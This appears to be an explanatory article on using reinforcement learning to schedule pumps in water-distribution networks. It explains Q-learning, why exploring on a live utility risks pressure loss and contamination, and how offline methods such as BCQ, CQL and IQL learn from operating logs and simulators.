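# Reinforcement learning for water networks and other critical infrastructure: why controllers learn from logs and simulators

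## Reinforcement learning and how a water network is run

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. In the basic form of the method, the controller tries actions, receives a score for each result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that scored well, without being told which action is right. Many of the method's best-known successes are in games, where a bad move does no harm. Researchers have since applied it to equipment that towns depend on, such as water pumps, power grids and cooling plants. A bad action there can cut off people's water, so developers usually train the controller on records of past operation or in a simulator instead of on the equipment itself.

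A town's water network is a convenient first example because its daily decisions are few and easy to picture, but hard to get right.

### The network and the people who run it

A distribution network carries drinking water from a treatment plant or wells to the taps. According to the National Research Council's *Drinking Water Distribution Systems* (2006), these networks span almost a million miles in the United States, and each may serve anywhere from 25 people to several million. EPANET's *The Network Model*, a chapter in the manual of a hydraulic simulator that many utilities use, describes a network as nodes connected by links. The nodes are reservoirs, junctions and tanks. A reservoir is a source so large that nothing downstream changes its level. Junctions are the points where pipes meet and customers draw water. A tank holds a limited volume, so its level rises and falls through the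 day. The links are pipes, which lose pressure to friction; pumps, which add pressure; and valves, which limit pressure or flow.

Utilities put tanks on hills or towers because height creates pressure. An elevated tank can keep supplying the streets below it while every pump is off, so operators can choose when to pump.

Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, describe a real facility where water goes from wells through treatment into a reservoir, and four pumps of different sizes lift it to two tanks about 47 metres higher. The tanks together hold 16,000 cubic metres and are 10 metres deep. The pumps run at fixed speed, normally one at a time, so the operators decide which pump to run, if any, and when. They fill the tanks before the daily peak in consumption and then let the level drop through the day, so that fresh water replaces old. They keep at least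 3 metres of water in reserve for unexpected events and generally use each pump at most once a day.

That routine is a compromise between conflicting aims. If only supply and pressure mattered, operators would keep the tanks full. Most networks also hold back water for firefighting, and the National Research Council notes that the extra storage and wider pipes this requires mean water takes longer to reach customers. *Protecting Water Quality Through Water Age Management* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that as water ages, its chlorine reacts away, microbes can multiply and unwanted by-products of disinfection build up. One utility serving 2.2 million people in the southern United States had four weeks of bad bacterial tests before it found that maintenance crews had left 44 valves shut, causing water to stand in parts of the system. Pumping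 schedules also affect water age, and EPA lists better filling and draining of tanks among the remedies.

Water systems use 7–8% of the world's electricity, mainly for pumping, according to *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025). Where the tariff changes during the day, a utility saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap and supplying water from the tank when it is expensive. But adjusting the schedule to every price change means starting and stopping the pumps often, which wears them out. There is no market rate for trading electricity costs against pump wear or the age of the water in the tank. Operators make this trade-off by habit and judgement, but anyone who automates the job has to write it down.

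### SCADA, setpoints and the usual ways to control pumps

Operators usually monitor and control the pumps from a control room, through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example in which the control centre polls its remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The centre logs the readings, displays them to the operators and can send new setpoints back. A setpoint is a target value, such as a pressure, which a small controller at the site holds by adjusting a pump or valve. With fixed-speed pumps, the command may just be "on" or "off". Most training logs come from the data historian, the database that stores the readings, which was in place long before anyone thought of using it for machine learning.

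Control therefore has layers. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) call the lower layer, which holds a setpoint, "regulatory control" and the upper layer, which chooses the setpoint, "setpoint scheduling". Researchers have tried RL on both. Pump scheduling belongs to the upper layer, where three older methods already exist.

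The simplest way to control a pump is with fixed rules. One pair of rules in the EPANET manual stops a pump when the tank level rises above 19.1 and starts it again when the level falls below 17.1. The gap keeps the pump from switching on and off repeatedly around a single threshold. Another pair starts the pump at a level of 12 during the day and 14 at night. Such rules are easy for an operator to check and need no forecast, but they don't adjust for tomorrow's prices or a heatwave. They are also a common baseline for newer methods. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of simulated test problems for RL, compares its learned pump controller with the tank-level rules that came with the network file.

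An optimised schedule uses more information. A program takes a demand forecast, the tariff and a model of the network, and searches for the cheapest plan that stays within the limits, often hour by hour for a day ahead. Donâncio and colleagues list linear optimisation, genetic algorithms and branch and bound, which discards groups of plans once it can show that none of them beats the best plan found so far. They write that some of these methods become too slow on large networks, while others commit to decisions many steps ahead and cope badly when conditions differ from the forecast.

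Model predictive control (MPC) deals with the second problem by planning again and again. Ürkmez and colleagues built an MPC controller for Randers, a Danish town of about 64,000 people, where it sets the flow from two pumping stations that feed three tanks. Its model of the tanks fits on one line:

next levels = A × levels + B₁ × pump flows + B₂ × demand + error

A, B₁ and B₂ are tables of constants that the researchers fitted to runs of a detailed EPANET simulation. Every hour the controller reads the tank levels, plans the next 24 hours to minimize electricity cost, and carries out only the first hour of the plan.

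Over 100 simulated days with moderate errors, a version of the controller that planned as if the error term were zero cost €387 a day and broke the tank-level limits 391 times. The researchers' own version, which plans for any error within known bounds, cost €421 a day and never broke them. A cruder version that just kept a safety margin from the limits also never broke them, and cost €408 a day. In the hardest test, with errors at their worst and demand forecasts off by up to 10% of peak demand, every version broke the limits more than 2,000 times because the pumps lacked the capacity to catch up. All these results come from a simulation that favoured the controller, because the simulated town followed the same one-line model that the controller used for planning, apart from the errors that the researchers injected.

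MPC is thus a serious alternative to RL, and a fair comparison should include it. It needs a good explicit model and an optimisation at every decision. On Randers that optimisation took about four seconds, which is fast enough for hourly decisions. According to Bloor and colleagues, MPC has difficulty with strongly nonlinear systems, uncertainty that is hard to formulate, and on/off choices, whose combinations multiply quickly. RL does the heavy computation during training, so choosing an action afterwards takes only one quick evaluation of a formula.

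### The terms of RL, with one tank and one pump

An imaginary network has one tank and one pump, and its controller decides once an hour whether to run the pump. If the pump runs, the tank level rises by 1 metre in that hour, and if it doesn't, customers draw the level down by 1 metre.

The **state** is the situation in which the controller has to decide, here just the tank level. The **action** is "on" or "off". The **reward** is the number that scores each hour: −2 for electricity if the pump ran, a further −20 if the hour ends with less than 3 metres in the tank, and otherwise 0. Bloor and colleagues minimise costs where others maximise rewards, but only the sign differs. A **policy** is the rule that maps the state to an action. It can be as simple as "run the pump at 3 metres or below, otherwise leave it off", or it can be a neural network with a million parameters.

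A good policy has to look beyond the current hour, since switching the pump off always saves money at first. RL therefore scores a policy by the sum of all later rewards, each weighted by how far off it is:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards and penalties count now. With hourly steps and γ = 0.9, a penalty of −20 ten hours ahead counts as about −7. The right value depends on the length of a step. Donâncio and colleagues use one-minute steps, 1,440 to the day, so even γ = 0.99 would shrink a penalty one day ahead to less than a millionth of its size. A controller with that setting would have practically no reason to fill the tank overnight for the morning.

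The **action value** Q(s, a) is the discounted sum the controller can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. If the action values are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, finds these values by correcting guesses. It starts with a table of arbitrary numbers, one for each pair of state and action. After every step it changes one entry:

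Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, and the step size α sets how much of that difference to correct.

Suppose the tank stands at 4 metres and the table so far has −2 for "off" and −3 for "on". "Off" looks better, so the pump stays off. The hour brings a reward of 0 and the level drops to 3 metres, where the table has −6 for "on" and −20 for "off". With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5:

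- better-informed guess: 0 + 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4
- difference from the old guess: −5.4 − (−2) = −3.4
- new entry for "off" at 4 metres: −2 + 0.5 × (−3.4) = −3.7

The update has carried the penalty for a low tank back one hour, to the decision that led to it. It has also changed the ranking at 4 metres from "off" to "on", which is a mistake. If the updates continue long enough in this small world, the two entries settle at about −9.5 for "off" and −9.7 for "on", so the best policy waits until the level reaches 3 metres before it pumps. Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to reach the correct table only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks α suitably as it goes. That includes repeatedly switching the pump off at 3 metres, which draws down the reserve each time.

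Real problems have too many states for a table, because the water level varies continuously and the hour, season and demand also matter. Developers therefore usually train a neural network to estimate Q. A real controller also faces partial observability, meaning that its sensors measure some levels and flows but not the demand in each street or whether a valve was left closed by mistake. Developers partly make up for this by adding inputs such as the time of day, the previous action or recent readings.

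### Where a policy can learn

The update above uses a state, an action, a reward and the next state. These can come from any of three sources, and the calculation is the same for each.

On the **live system**, the policy controls the real pumps and learns from the results, so its data reflect how the network actually behaves. But learning the effect of an untried action requires online exploration, which means deliberately taking random actions or actions whose effects are uncertain. A utility has strong reasons to refuse this because customers depend on its water.

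A **simulator** is a program that computes the next state, usually from physical equations, as EPANET does. The policy can drain a simulated tank a thousand times in an afternoon without draining a real one. What it learns applies to the real network only as far as the simulation matches it.

**Logs** are time-stamped records of what the plant's sensors read and what its controls did. Q-learning can use them because its formula uses the value of the best next action in the table, even if the operator chose a different one. Whoever or whatever made the decisions in the logs is called the behaviour policy. Offline RL means learning from a fixed record like this, without acting on the system during training. Its weakness shows in the one-tank example, where careful operators never switch the pump off at 3 metres, so their logs contain no evidence of what would happen if they did.

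Projects often combine logs and simulators. Donâncio and colleagues' simulator runs on recorded water consumption because it cannot generate customer demand itself. Other developers fit a statistical model to logs and then train against it as if it were a simulator, but any gaps in the logs carry over to the model. A policy may also be trained on one source and tested on another. If a policy trained on logs is tested only in a simulator, a good score is still a simulation result.

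A policy can also keep learning after it takes control. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method for bioprocesses, in which a policy first trains at length on an approximate model and then continues training on the process itself, adapting to correct for the model's errors. The second stage needs far less experimentation than training from scratch on the process. But because training continues, the policy running the plant may come to differ from the one the engineers approved.

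## Why trial and error is ruled out on a live utility

The case against training a controller on a working water network rests on five claims: a controller that learns by trial has to take some bad actions, bad actions on a utility harm people or equipment, nobody can reset the plant after a mistake, data arrive slowly, and conditions change before the controller has gathered enough data. The conclusion is sound for a controller that starts from nothing, but mainly because of the harm and the slow data. The other three claims are only partly true.

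### Bad actions and forbidden ones

Q-learning has to keep trying every action, even switching the pump off at 3 metres in the one-tank network. The most common way to ensure this is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the controller picks a random action with a small probability ε, often around 10%, and otherwise picks the action it currently estimates to be best. A random action sometimes leads to an improvement, but in a plant that experienced people already run well, it will more often make things worse.

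However, a controller doesn't have to try every bad action to learn. If engineers never let the tank fall below 3 metres, the controller doesn't need to learn what happens there. They can add a fixed rule that starts the pump at that level, whatever the policy chooses, and let the controller explore above it, where a mistake wastes some electricity. This works for any limit that engineers know in advance and a sensor measures all the time, such as tank level, but much of what can go wrong in the pipes doesn't meet those conditions.

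### Pressure

Most US states require water pressure in the network to be at least 20 pounds per square inch (psi), so that firefighters can draw enough water, according to EPA's *Protecting Water Quality Through Distribution System Pressure Management* (2021). That is the pressure under about 14 metres of water. States with an upper limit usually set it between 60 and 150 psi. The Illinois Administrative Code's *System Design* requires designers to keep at least 20 psi at ground level at every point "under all conditions of flow", and a normal working pressure of 35 psi in most mains. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *System pressure and storage* has much the same wording, and neither rule makes an exception for a controller that is still being trained.

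English customers have weaker protection, in the form of compensation. Affinity Water pays £50 to a customer whose supply falls below seven metres of head (about 10 psi) twice within 28 days, for at least an hour each time. In July 2025 the UK government doubled the standard payment to £50 and allowed up to five payments a year, as it announced in *Customers to receive up to £2000 for water service failures*. An experiment that caused two such drops in a thousand homes would cost £50,000 in compensation.

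The health reason for these limits is that pipes have leaks, which let dirty water in when the pressure inside drops below that of the surrounding groundwater. In *The Potential for Health Risks from Intrusion of Contaminants*, a paper prepared for EPA, LeChevallier, Gullick and Karim (2015) give modelled volumes for a 30-second loss of pressure. They include 0.2 gallons through an eighth-inch hole after a power failure, with a foot of groundwater above the pipe, and 335 gallons through a two-inch hole after a main break, with ten feet of groundwater. The paper also describes 66 samples of soil and water that researchers took from right beside the pipes of eight utilities. About half contained faecal bacteria and 56% contained viruses, mostly the vaccine strain of polio, which can only have come from sewage.

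Pressure can collapse like this because of a pump or valve that moves too fast. Moving water has momentum, and if something stops it suddenly, the energy turns into a pressure wave that runs back and forth through the pipes. Engineers call this a surge, or water hammer. Its size follows from the Joukowsky equation:

pressure change (in feet of water) = wave speed × change in water speed / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. In a rigid pipe the wave travels at about 4,660 feet per second, so stopping water that moves at 1 foot per second adds 4,660 / 32.2 ≈ 145 feet of head, or 63 psi. Real pipes stretch a little, which slows the wave, and LeChevallier and colleagues give 50 to 60 psi as a rule of thumb. The wave also lowers pressure, and on the downstream side of a closing valve the drop comes first.

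A learner might do such damage without it ever showing up in its data. In one network, high-speed loggers recorded a pressure of −4.4 psi during a power cut at a pumping station, and the pressure stayed negative for 24 seconds. A control centre that polls its sites once a minute can easily miss that, and so can a policy that gets its readings from the control centre. *Managing risks from virus intrusion into water distribution systems* (2011) notes that utilities rarely monitor these events or set alarms for them because they are so brief. If the pressure drop is missing from the data, the reward can't penalise it, and the controller won't learn to avoid causing another.

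A single random pump command is unlikely to cause negative pressure. When researchers put fast loggers on about ten networks in routine operation, they rarely saw negative pressures. But every negative pressure that LeChevallier and colleagues knew of followed a power cut or some other pump shutdown, and a controller exploring at random will shut down pumps. Some equipment makes each command gentler by starting and stopping pumps gradually, but it doesn't reduce the number of commands.

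### Disinfectant, fire reserve and wear

The limits on chlorine leave more room for error. *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), allows systems that draw on rivers and lakes to let the disinfectant in water entering the network fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre for up to four hours. A controller that acts once a minute takes 240 steps in that time, so it could dose too little for a while and still comply. The upper limit for chlorine is 4.0 milligrams per litre, as in the Illinois Administrative Code's *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)*.

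In the network, the rule allows disinfectant to be undetectable in no more than 5% of each month's samples, and a utility violates it by exceeding that limit two months in a row. Pump schedules affect the result by changing the age of the water. A controller that tried new schedules in March might therefore not be penalized until April or May, after tens of thousands of further decisions, with no way to tell which ones caused the violation.

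Trial and error teaches a controller the wrong lesson about rare disasters such as large fires, since nearly every trial goes well. City of Billings' *2019 Water Master Plan* (2019), from Montana, gives the typical firefighting need for single-family housing as 1,500 gallons a minute for two hours, or 180,000 gallons in storage. The US military's Unified Facilities Criteria have a similar rule that the fire quantity must stay in storage. A controller that ran the tank below that level every night would save money, and the records would show no harm until a large fire coincided with a low tank. Because the controller can't learn this limit safely by trial and error, engineers have to write it in by hand.

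Pump wear is the least dramatic harm from trial and error, and the easiest to calculate. The Government of Ontario's design guidelines, *Pumping facilities*, recommend controls that limit how often pumps start and stop and prevent several from starting at once. At the facility Donâncio and colleagues describe, the controller chooses each minute to run one of four pumps or none. An epsilon-greedy controller that made 10% of these choices at random would make 144 random choices a day on average, each of which could start or stop a pump.

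- decisions in a day: 24 × 60 = 1,440
- random decisions: 10% of 1,440 = 144
- random decisions that differ from the plan: 4/5 of 144 ≈ 115

The last figure is lower because one random pick in five happens to match the plan. Most of the 115 departures last one minute before the controller goes back to what it was doing, so the pumps change over more than 200 times a day. The human operators generally use each pump at most once a day. Donâncio and colleagues point out that epsilon-greedy exploration conflicts with the need to limit switching. They add that the controller also learns badly this way, because a good schedule holds the same choice for hours and a controller that is constantly interrupted seldom observes the result of doing so.

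### One plant, and one day of data per day

Letting the controller decide less often reduces switching, but it also reduces the data it collects. The table uses a round figure of one million decisions for training a neural network from scratch, with the same 10% of random choices among five options.

| One decision every | Time to collect a million | Departures from the plan per day |
|---|---|---|
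| minute | 694 days | 115 |
| 5 minutes | 9.5 years | 23 |
| hour | 114 years | 2 |

At two departures a day the pumps would be fine, and the training would outlive everyone involved.

The figure of a million is far too high for a small problem. The one-tank network with ten possible levels has 20 entries in its table, and a learner could plausibly fill them in within a month or two. For neural networks, a million may be too low. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave each of their learners 30,000 training episodes on simulated balancing and walking tasks. In the pump-scheduling problem, where an episode lasts one day, that many would take 82 years. Some of those learners settled much earlier, and some algorithms need less data, but the number of episodes would have to fall by a factor of hundreds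 to make training on a live network practical.

The number of decisions also overstates how much a controller can learn from them. A tank's level at 10:01 is nearly the same as at 10:00, so a million minutes of data provide far fewer than a million separate lessons. They cover only 694 days and at most two summers, and a controller learning on the live network can practise for a July heatwave only in July.

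Game-playing programs get round slow learning by running hundreds of copies of the game at once, but a town has only one water network. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observed in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that real systems in general have no separate training environment, so every training step is also a step of actual operation. On a water network, customers would drink the water supplied while the controller was still learning.

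Operators also can't restart the network after a failed attempt, as a programmer restarts a game. Donâncio and colleagues included this constraint in their test problem, where each day starts with the tank level left from the day before. The lack of a reset matters less for some mistakes than for others. Operators refill the tanks every day, so the effects of a badly timed hour of pumping are usually gone by the next morning. But a burst main needs a repair crew, and contaminated water can't be recalled once people have drunk it.

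The weakest of the five claims is that conditions change too fast. Over the years that training would take, pumps lose efficiency, deposits build up in pipes, new customers connect, and the utility signs a new electricity contract. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use pump wear as an example of a change that sensors don't measure directly but that makes the plant respond differently to the controller. But much of the network, such as the volume of its tanks, stays the same. Old logs and simulators also go out of date as conditions change, so drift is no reason to prefer them to the live system. If anything, it is a reason to use fresh data, which a utility can collect without random actions.

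### The list of 2019 and what came after

Engineers commonly knew of these difficulties before machine-learning researchers began to document them systematically. The best-known attempt, a 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester of Google and DeepMind, lists nine challenges in applying RL research to real equipment. Its examples come from robots, data centres and recommender systems, but each challenge has a counterpart in a water network.

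| Challenge in the 2019 list | Counterpart in a water network |
|---|---|
| Training from fixed logs of another controller | The historian holds only what operators chose to do |
| Learning on the real system from few samples | One network, one day of data per day |
| Many continuous states and actions | Levels, flows and pump speeds across a whole town |
| Safety limits that a policy must rarely or never break | 20 psi at every point |
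| Hidden conditions, drift and randomness | Worn pumps, a valve that someone left shut |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Electricity cost against water age |
| Operators who want explanations | Staff who answer for the supply |
| Decisions in real time | Easy at one a minute, hard for surges |
| Long or unknown delays | Stale water that shows up in samples days later |

According to the paper, system owners often decide whether to let a learning controller near their equipment by how well its first version performs. A controller that learns only by trial and error knows nothing at first, so it would fail this test before taking any action.

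Engineers have had usable simulators of water flow through pipes for decades, so one part of the 2019 argument fits water networks poorly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that real systems rarely have a good simulator, and concluded that the learning must use data from the real system. Their premise fits the chemistry of a treatment plant better.

In the 2020 follow-up, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues turned eight of the nine challenges, all except explanations, into adjustable features of simulated tasks and measured how much each one hurt two of the leading algorithms of the time. Performance worsened as delays in sensing or acting increased, up to 20 steps. Delayed rewards mattered less, and the algorithms coped until the delay reached about 100 steps. With one-minute steps, however, that is less than two hours, while water ages over days. When several challenges were combined in one task,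 both algorithms failed quickly even though each challenge was mild. The tasks involved simulated walking robots, so the numbers don't apply to pumps. But a method that copes with each difficulty separately still may not cope when they all occur together, as they do at a utility.

Later work has moved towards getting experience from models and logs instead of the live plant. Bloor and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, call the cost of acquiring data a significant obstacle for batch processes in the chemical industry, which adds to the appeal of training on an approximate model first. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) considers plants that have no usable model, where any misstep during a start-up spoils product immediately. Its controller learns from the logs of past start-ups instead. When it chooses an action, it incurs one penalty for straying from what the logs contain and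 another for moving valves and other actuators too quickly. Learning from fixed logs, the first item on the 2019 list, has become a field of its own.

### Safe exploration and the step test

Another line of research keeps the exploration and tries to make it harmless. Safe exploration means that a controller tries new actions while staying within set limits during the learning itself, and not just once it has finished. The usual mathematical starting point is the constrained decision problem:

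maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every limit k

R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, Cₖ(π) is the expected amount by which it violates limit k, and Vₖ is the amount of violation engineers will accept.

A limit on an expected value can still allow a serious failure at a utility. Suppose the limit is an average of one minute a day below 20 psi. A policy that keeps pressure above 20 psi for 99 days and then leaves a district without pressure for 100 minutes on the next day meets that limit exactly. Bloor and colleagues remark that satisfying limits on average is typically not enough for engineering systems. One stricter version requires the plant to be within its limits at each step with probability 1 − δ. If δ is one in a thousand, a controller that acts every minute may still break a limit 1.44 times a day on average. Reducing that to once a year requires a δ of about two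 in a million, and no utility has the data to check a probability that small for actions it has never tried.

Some methods aim to prevent violations altogether. A safety layer is software between the policy and the equipment that predicts the effect of each proposed action and replaces the action if that effect would be unsafe. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work in which a learner with such a layer completed its training without any violations. Other methods start from conditions known to be safe and move outwards, predicting at each point whether the neighbouring conditions are safe too. A third group breaks limits during training and is designed only to make the finished policy respect them, so this training has to be done in a simulator rather than on a live network.

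Every method that protects the plant during training has to predict what an untried action will do, using physics, logs or an engineer's judgement. Safe exploration can therefore extend existing knowledge of a plant but can't replace it. That knowledge is good for tank levels but harder to get for surges, because EPANET calculates a series of steady flows and leaves out pressure waves, which need a separate, more detailed model. An emergency backup doesn't solve the problem either. The 2020 paper warns that a learner with a watchdog controller behind it can come to rely on the watchdog routinely.

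Engineers already experiment on live plants, which is a good objection to much of this. In a step test, an engineer makes a modest change to one input, such as a 5% change in a pump's speed, waits for the plant to settle and records the response. Engineers have tuned controllers and built models for MPC this way for decades. It is hard to see why software shouldn't be allowed to do the same, within the same bounds and with the same person watching. Developers have let policies explore within limits on working chiller plants, where a bad hour would probably just leave a building too warm.

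Ordinary human operation can also cause harm. EPA describes a utility serving 1.3 million people that installed pressure monitors after three breaks on the same main. The monitors recorded pressures from below zero to 323 psi and 15 distinct fluctuations a day, all caused by how staff operated the valves. New procedures cut the peak to 160 psi. A cautious learning controller might well have operated the valves more gently than those crews did.

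So some experiments on a live utility are allowed, but even a familiar test can go badly. In spring 2001 one utility stopped and restarted its main pumps as part of an annual check of the flow meters at its treatment plant. Several miles away, the pressure fell to −10 psi and stayed negative for 16 seconds. The staff repeated the test with the valves closing over 30 seconds instead of 20, and the pressure went negative again. LeChevallier and colleagues report that tests on fire hydrants, with valves opening at different speeds, produced surges but no negative pressures in the network. It took special loggers to tell which of these bounded experiments were safe.

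Step tests also differ from trial-and-error learning because the engineer already knows the form of the model. The tank model for Randers, for example, is one line with three tables of constants, and a limited number of well-chosen changes is enough to fit a model like this. A neural network that learns by trial and error starts without the physics, so it needs vastly more attempts. The success of step tests therefore supports fitting a model and then planning or training with it, but not learning from scratch on the live pumps.

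Live tests would also produce far less data than routine logging. A utility that approved one test every day, which would be a lot, would have 365 results after a year. In the same year, its data historian, recording once a minute, would store 525,600 sets of readings from ordinary operation at no extra risk.

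## Learning from operating logs, and where it fails

A year of readings from the historian, stored with the pump commands, is already a training set for Q-learning. Each row gives a state s and the action a that the operators took, and the row after it gives the next state s′. Developers compute the reward r from the readings, for instance from the electricity used. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the task in these terms. A fixed dataset

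D = { (s, a, r, s′) }

comes from a behaviour policy π_β, which may be unknown. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward, J(π). That expectation covers what would happen if π ran the plant, whereas every row of D records what happened under π_β.

Many ordinary RL algorithms reuse old data, but they also collect new data by running each updated policy on the system. Levine and colleagues warn that algorithms that learn well this way often fail on a fixed dataset. They also saw the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign of how weak offline RL was in 2020, since hand-built simulators would often be unnecessary if training on logs worked.

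### How an untested action comes to look best

When a neural network replaces the table, Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = average over D of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

The pair (s, a) always comes from the logs, but the maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there.

In the one-tank network, careful operators always run the pump at 3 metres. Suppose the table starts with 0 in every entry. "Off" at 3 metres never occurs in the logs, so its entry stays at 0. Running the pump uses electricity, so "on" gets a negative value and "off" has the higher value. The update for the previous hour then gives "off" at 4 metres a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Training produces a policy that never pumps at 3 metres, with a predicted value of 0. The true value of "off" at 3 metres is about −30, made up of the penalty for a low tank and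 the cost of all later pumping. A single trial on a live tank would start to correct the entry, but offline training allows no trials.

A neural network has no blank entries. It extrapolates from the logged actions to the others, and some of its guesses are too high and some too low. Suppose five actions have the same true value, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the five is too high by about 2.3 on average (the expected maximum of five standard normal draws, 1.163, times 2). That excess enters the target for the previous step, where another maximum adds 2.3 more. If this recurs at every step with γ = 0.99, the bias approaches

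2.3 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 2.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 230

The bias is larger than the total electricity cost of running the pump at every step forever, which, at 2 a step, gives a value of −200.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a Q-network overvalues all five actions equally, the ranking stays correct, and with γ = 0.9 the total would be only 23. But the errors tend to be largest for actions missing from the logs, so the highest estimate usually belongs to one of those actions. More logs of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same actions. Durkin and colleagues write that the usual stabilisers from online RL, such as a second Q-network or a slowly updated copy of the first, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

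An unfamiliar action can also take the plant into an unfamiliar state, where the estimates for all actions are guesses. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), which introduces ACPO, derives a worst-case guarantee that includes two kinds of loss. The loss from choosing differently in familiar states grows with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the loss from drifting into different states grows with the square of that. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

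### Keeping the policy close to the logs

The simplest remedy is to do without action values and copy the operators. Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, trains the policy to give the logged actions a high probability:

minimise − (average over D of log π(a | s))

Imitating the operators doesn't involve taking a maximum, so nothing gets overestimated. But the policy copies the operators' bad habits along with their good ones and cannot improve on them. A common variant imitates only the best-scoring days, but on a water network those may be the days when customers used little water.

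Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) keeps the action values but restricts the maximum to actions the operators might have taken. A separate model G(a | s), trained by imitation, estimates how likely each action was. In the version for discrete choices, the policy is

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among those with G(a | s) / max G(· | s) > τ

With τ = 0.3, an action qualifies only if it was more than 30% as likely as the operators' most common action. In the one-tank network, G gives "off" at 3 metres a probability near zero. The maximum therefore excludes its never-updated value of 0, and "on" gets its correct value of about −10.5. However, BCQ also rules out good actions that operators never tried. If they never pumped at two in the morning, BCQ won't choose to pump then, even if electricity is cheap at that hour.

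Implicit Q-learning (IQL) goes further and never evaluates an unlogged action at all. It estimates the value V(s) of each state from logged actions alone, with a lopsided version of squared error that Durkin and colleagues write as

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the logged actions. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so V(s) moves towards the value of the better actions. V(s′) then replaces the maximum in the Q-learning loss. IQL can pick the best action operators took in each situation, but not one they didn't take.

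Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available and lowers the values of those missing from the logs. Bloor and colleagues give its loss for costs. For rewards, the signs flip and the extra term is

c × average over D of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all actions a′, while a is the logged one, and the log of the sum acts as a smooth maximum. At 3 metres, with values of −10.5 for "on" and 0 for "off", the bracket is about 10.5. Training shrinks it by lowering "off" and raising "on". Once "off" has fallen to −30, the bracket is practically zero and the adjustment stops. CQL lowers the values of good unlogged actions as well as bad ones, and its values are no longer accurate forecasts of the actual reward. Developers also have to choose a weight c that is large enough to remove the overestimates but not so large that the method becomes close to imitation.

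Random ensemble mixture (REM) reduces the errors by averaging. It trains K estimates of Q and combines them at each update with random weights that add up to 1:

Q(s, a) = w₁ Q₁(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a)

A plain average of four estimates with independent errors would halve the standard deviation from 2 to 1 and reduce the bias in the five-action example from 2.3 to about 1.2. But networks trained on the same logs tend to make the same mistakes, and REM has no term that favours logged actions. If all K networks overvalue switching off at 3 metres, their average does too. Researchers have tried both REM and BCQ on the logs of a real pumping station.

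A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest estimate instead of the average. Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, train N networks towards a target that, apart from a term that keeps the policy's choices varied, is

r + γ × min over j of Qⱼ(s′, a′)

The networks usually disagree most where the data are thin, so taking the minimum of their estimates penalises unfamiliar actions without a model of the operators. However, training takes N times as much compute, and the method can reject an action just because it is new.

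Model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO) fits a learned model of the plant to the logs and trains the policy inside it. The policy can then practise sequences that never occurred in full. To keep it away from places where the model is unreliable, MOPO reduces each predicted reward r̂:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error, usually from an ensemble of models fitted to the same logs. The models can share an error, in which case u is too low and the penalty gives too little protection. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a method that uses a learned model without a penalty. It scored 30.3 on a simulated hopping robot, compared with 6.2 for MOPO, though the best method on that task was a conservative one, which scored 30.7.

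HOFLON, the controller that Durkin and colleagues built for plant start-ups, avoids the repeated maximum by learning Q from the total discounted reward that followed each logged action. It takes a maximum only when choosing an action, so in the five-action example the bias would stay near 2.3 instead of growing to 230. But because the logged totals depend on what the old controller did afterwards, HOFLON can improve each decision but estimates its value as if the old controller would make all the later ones.

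### Results on industrial benchmarks

Most evidence on these methods comes from simulators. Researchers generate logs from a simulated plant, train the policy on them, and then run the policy in the same simulator.

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on the start-up of a simulated polymer reactor. Their logs covered 100 runs of 100 hours each under a conventional controller, 20,000 rows in all. The average total reward was 10,135 for the logged runs, 10,583 for IQL and 13,044 for HOFLON. The researchers had varied the conventional controller's tuning at random from run to run, so the logs included both good and bad start-ups. Logs from a plant that has kept one tuning for years would contain much less for a controller to learn from.

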